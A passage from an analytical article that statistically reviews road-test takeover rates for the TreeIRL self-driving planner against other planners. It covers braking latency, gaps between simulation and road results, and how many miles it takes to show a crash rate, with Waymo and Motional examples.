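| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 | 11–32 | 2 | 134.2 |
| Plain MCTS | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 | 5–14 | 0 | – |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 | 4–13 | 31 | 2.84 |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 | 1.1–2.0 | 11 | 5.85 |

TreeIRL drove more than twice as far between takeovers as plain MCTS. If the two were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The scorer therefore probably helped, but the true improvement could range from almost none to fivefold. The comparison with DriveIRL-Safe is about as uncertain. DriveIRL was clearly worse than the other three.

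DriveIRL-Safe's filter made takeovers almost five times rarer than with DriveIRL, but the team flagged slow driving twice as often. TreeIRL went further between takeovers than either and had only two slow-driving events in 268 miles. Plain MCTS had none in 116 miles, but the underlying rates could be the same.

### Where the hundredfold improvement comes from

Across all safety takeovers, TreeIRL was about 12 times better than DriveIRL, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 24. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about a hundred times safer, but that figure holds only for takeovers in which the safety driver prevented a collision with the car ahead.

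| Planner | Car ahead | Cut-in | Traffic light | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Plain MCTS | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| DriveIRL | 25 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

DriveIRL needed a takeover because of the car ahead every 2.57 miles, while TreeIRL drove 268.4 miles, 104 times as far, without one. Because TreeIRL had no such takeovers, the data give only an upper limit on its true rate. By the rule of three, that rate could be as high as one every 89 miles, which would make the improvement about 35-fold. For traffic lights, the improvement was about eightfold.

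The last column is the total minus the three named kinds of takeover. It holds 11 of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers, and Tomov and colleagues do not describe these 11. Some may have involved faults in other parts of the system, or vehicles or obstacles that the car needed to steer around, which TreeIRL cannot do. DriveIRL had no takeovers in this column in 64 miles, but would have had two or three at TreeIRL's rate. TreeIRL is much better at braking for other vehicles, but there is no sign that it improved on whatever caused these 11 takeovers.

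### A delay that turned gentle braking into harsh braking

Before the main test, Tomov and colleagues compared Lab2Car, the thorough but slow program that prepares plans for the car's controls, with the simpler smoother. They tried both on the road with DriveIRL and with plain MCTS.

| Planner and program | Miles | Miles per brake tap | Miles per harsh braking event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with Lab2Car | 40.8 | 1.57 | 40.8 |
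| DriveIRL with smoother | 34.8 | 0.87 | 8.70 |
| MCTS with Lab2Car | 62.1 | 0.60 | 5.17 |
| MCTS with smoother | 64.1 | 1.49 | 9.16 |

Lab2Car made DriveIRL's driving smoother but MCTS's rougher. As in simulation, this is probably because the braking recorded by the search gets ahead of the car's actual braking while Lab2Car is still working.

Suppose the planner runs every 20 milliseconds, commands a jerk of −2 metres per second cubed each time, and assumes after each run that the car has followed that command for 100 milliseconds. Each run then adds 0.2 metres per second squared to the planned braking. Lab2Car picks up the first plan, with braking of 0.2, and takes 200 milliseconds to process it. The planner runs nine more times during that period, so the next plan Lab2Car picks up has braking of 2.0. Moving from 0.2 to 2.0 in 200 milliseconds means a jerk of 9 metres per second cubed,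 more than twice the threshold for a brake tap. A car that had followed the same gentle commands in real time would be braking at only 0.4.

DriveIRL avoids this by planning from the car's measured state. Tomov and colleagues note that this may make it slower to react, since each plan has to wait for the car to respond to the last one. A designer could keep the record but assume the car has carried out only the commands that the controller has confirmed.

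The problem barely showed up in simulation. In 605 runs of the full system, MCTS averaged 0.29 brake taps per run with Lab2Car and 0.27 with the smoother. On the road, it tapped the brakes two and a half times as often with Lab2Car as with the smoother. The simulated system may not have reproduced the delays of the car's own computer.

### Why small differences grew on the road

The safety results changed even more between simulation and the road. In simulations of situations that the team had picked for their difficulty, DriveIRL had front collisions in 5 per cent of runs and TreeIRL in 3 per cent. At the speeds they drove, that is very roughly one collision every 3 miles for DriveIRL and every 5 for TreeIRL. Ordinary traffic on the road was easier for TreeIRL, which needed a takeover only every 18 miles, but not for DriveIRL, which needed one every mile and a half.

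Tomov and colleagues attribute part of this to the safety drivers' judgement. Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 5 metres per second, and the safety driver takes over if the car has not started braking 3 seconds before the projected collision. One planner starts braking at 3.2 seconds, when the gap is 16 metres, and a second at 2.6 seconds, when it is 13 metres. Both can avoid a collision by braking at less than 1 metre per second squared, so both get a perfect score in simulation. On the road, the driver always takes over from the second planner and never from the first.

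Engineers can check which takeovers were necessary by simulating what the car would have done without the safety driver. Tomov and colleagues did this and found that the car would have avoided a collision in a substantial number of cases, but they don't give the number. If half of DriveIRL's takeovers were unnecessary and all of TreeIRL's were needed, the twelvefold improvement would shrink to about sixfold. Resimulation is less reliable when the surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements, because their drivers may have been responding to the safety driver's braking.

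Tomov and colleagues argue that unnecessary takeovers still matter because a passenger would have been frightened too. That is a fair reason to count them when judging a taxi ride, but not when estimating how often the car would crash.

Plain MCTS handled cut-ins much better than DriveIRL on the road but only slightly better in simulation, and cautious drivers alone may not explain the mismatch. In the hard cut-ins on nuPlan, plain MCTS crashed in 31 per cent of scenarios and DriveIRL in 34 per cent. On the road, DriveIRL needed 12 takeovers for cut-ins in 64 miles and plain MCTS needed none in 116, a difference that chance cannot explain. Log replay may explain part of the mismatch, since it penalizes a car for straying from the recorded human's position, and MCTS had strayed further than DriveIRL. Cut-ins as abrupt as the simulated ones may also have been rare in those 116 miles.

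On comfort, DriveIRL went from the fewest brake taps in simulation to the most on the road, one every 0.43 miles. Tomov and colleagues think this is mainly because safety drivers brake suddenly when they take over. DriveIRL had about 150 brake taps and 45 takeovers, so takeovers would explain the gap with the other planners only if each one accounted for two taps. This is possible if drivers braked, eased off and braked again.

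However, DriveIRL went 1.57 miles per tap in the earlier test with the same controller program, nearly four times as far as in the main test, where no two planners differed by that much. Routes, traffic or the frequency of takeovers must have changed between the two sets of drives, and the same changes could have affected the comparison of planners. Tomov and colleagues list the areas they drove in, but not how many miles each planner drove in each area or at what time of day. Alternating the planners on the same routes would remove much of this doubt.

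The other three planners hardly differed in recorded brake taps, with one every 1.0 to 1.1 miles. But the test team flagged jerky driving almost five times as often with plain MCTS as with TreeIRL. The scorer may have improved the ride in ways that brake taps don't measure, or the team may have judged TreeIRL more leniently.

### How many miles a crash rate takes

Takeovers are popular with developers because they are frequent. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the distance needed to show that a system fails less often than a benchmark:

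n = λ₁ [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁) ]².

Here λ₀ is the benchmark's failure rate per mile and λ₁ is the true rate of the system under test. The two numbers correspond to 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A planner would need about 950 miles to show 20 per cent fewer takeovers than plain MCTS, if plain MCTS's rate of one every 7.68 miles is treated as known exactly, and 65 million miles to show 20 per cent fewer reported crashes than American drivers.

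Kalra and Paddock calculate that a system would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash just to show that it crashes no more often than American drivers, or 3.9 million miles without an injury to show the same for injuries. TreeIRL drove 268 miles, about one six-thousandth of the smaller figure. A system that crashed a hundred times as often as American drivers would still have a 95 per cent chance of covering that distance without a reported crash.

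These benchmarks count crashes, but researchers usually count a self-driving fleet's crashes per vehicle. According to the safety data page of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Against the per-vehicle rate, about 0.9 million crash-free miles would be enough. Even so, TreeIRL could match this rate of one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles without a safety driver only if fewer than one in about 17,000 of its takeovers prevented a reportable crash. Nobody knows the real proportion, and Tomov and colleagues' resimulations fall far short of showing that it is this low.

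Waymo has driven far enough to measure crash rates directly. When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo published data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the counts work out at about 3 and 58. A count of three is too small to be precise, but even the upper end of its 95 per cent range, about nine, would be 85 per cent below the human benchmark.

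Deaths alone remain too rare to compare with confidence. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three fatalities over this distance.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures include the hits from behind that Tomov and colleagues' front-collision measure leaves out. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, a reduction of only 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at intersections. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

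The human benchmark involves judgement, because Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the direction of the result. It examined 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged only 22 per cent serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

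These figures cover another company's complete system, including its sensors and forecasts, and Waymo does not credit them to any particular planning method, so they do not test MCTS. They show how much driving it takes to measure a crash rate, and that most of the evidence comes after a company has removed the safety driver.

### Motional's driverless service

Motional has now reached that stage. Broderick (2026) reports in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional's driverless cars serve Uber customers in Las Vegas. According to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), the service began on 2 December with the Ioniq 5, the model used in the TreeIRL tests. The cars had carried Uber passengers with a human at the wheel since March.

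The launch is not evidence of how well TreeIRL performs, because the version that Tomov and colleagues tested only sets the car's speed along its lane, while a taxi also has to change lanes and pull over. Motional does not appear to have published another road test of the planner in 2026.

AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026) reports that the company has driven more than a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas. That total includes miles with safety operators, who would have prevented some crashes. If 20 cars each drove 100 miles a day without anyone at the wheel, they would need about 15 months to cover 0.9 million miles, and longer if any of them crashed.
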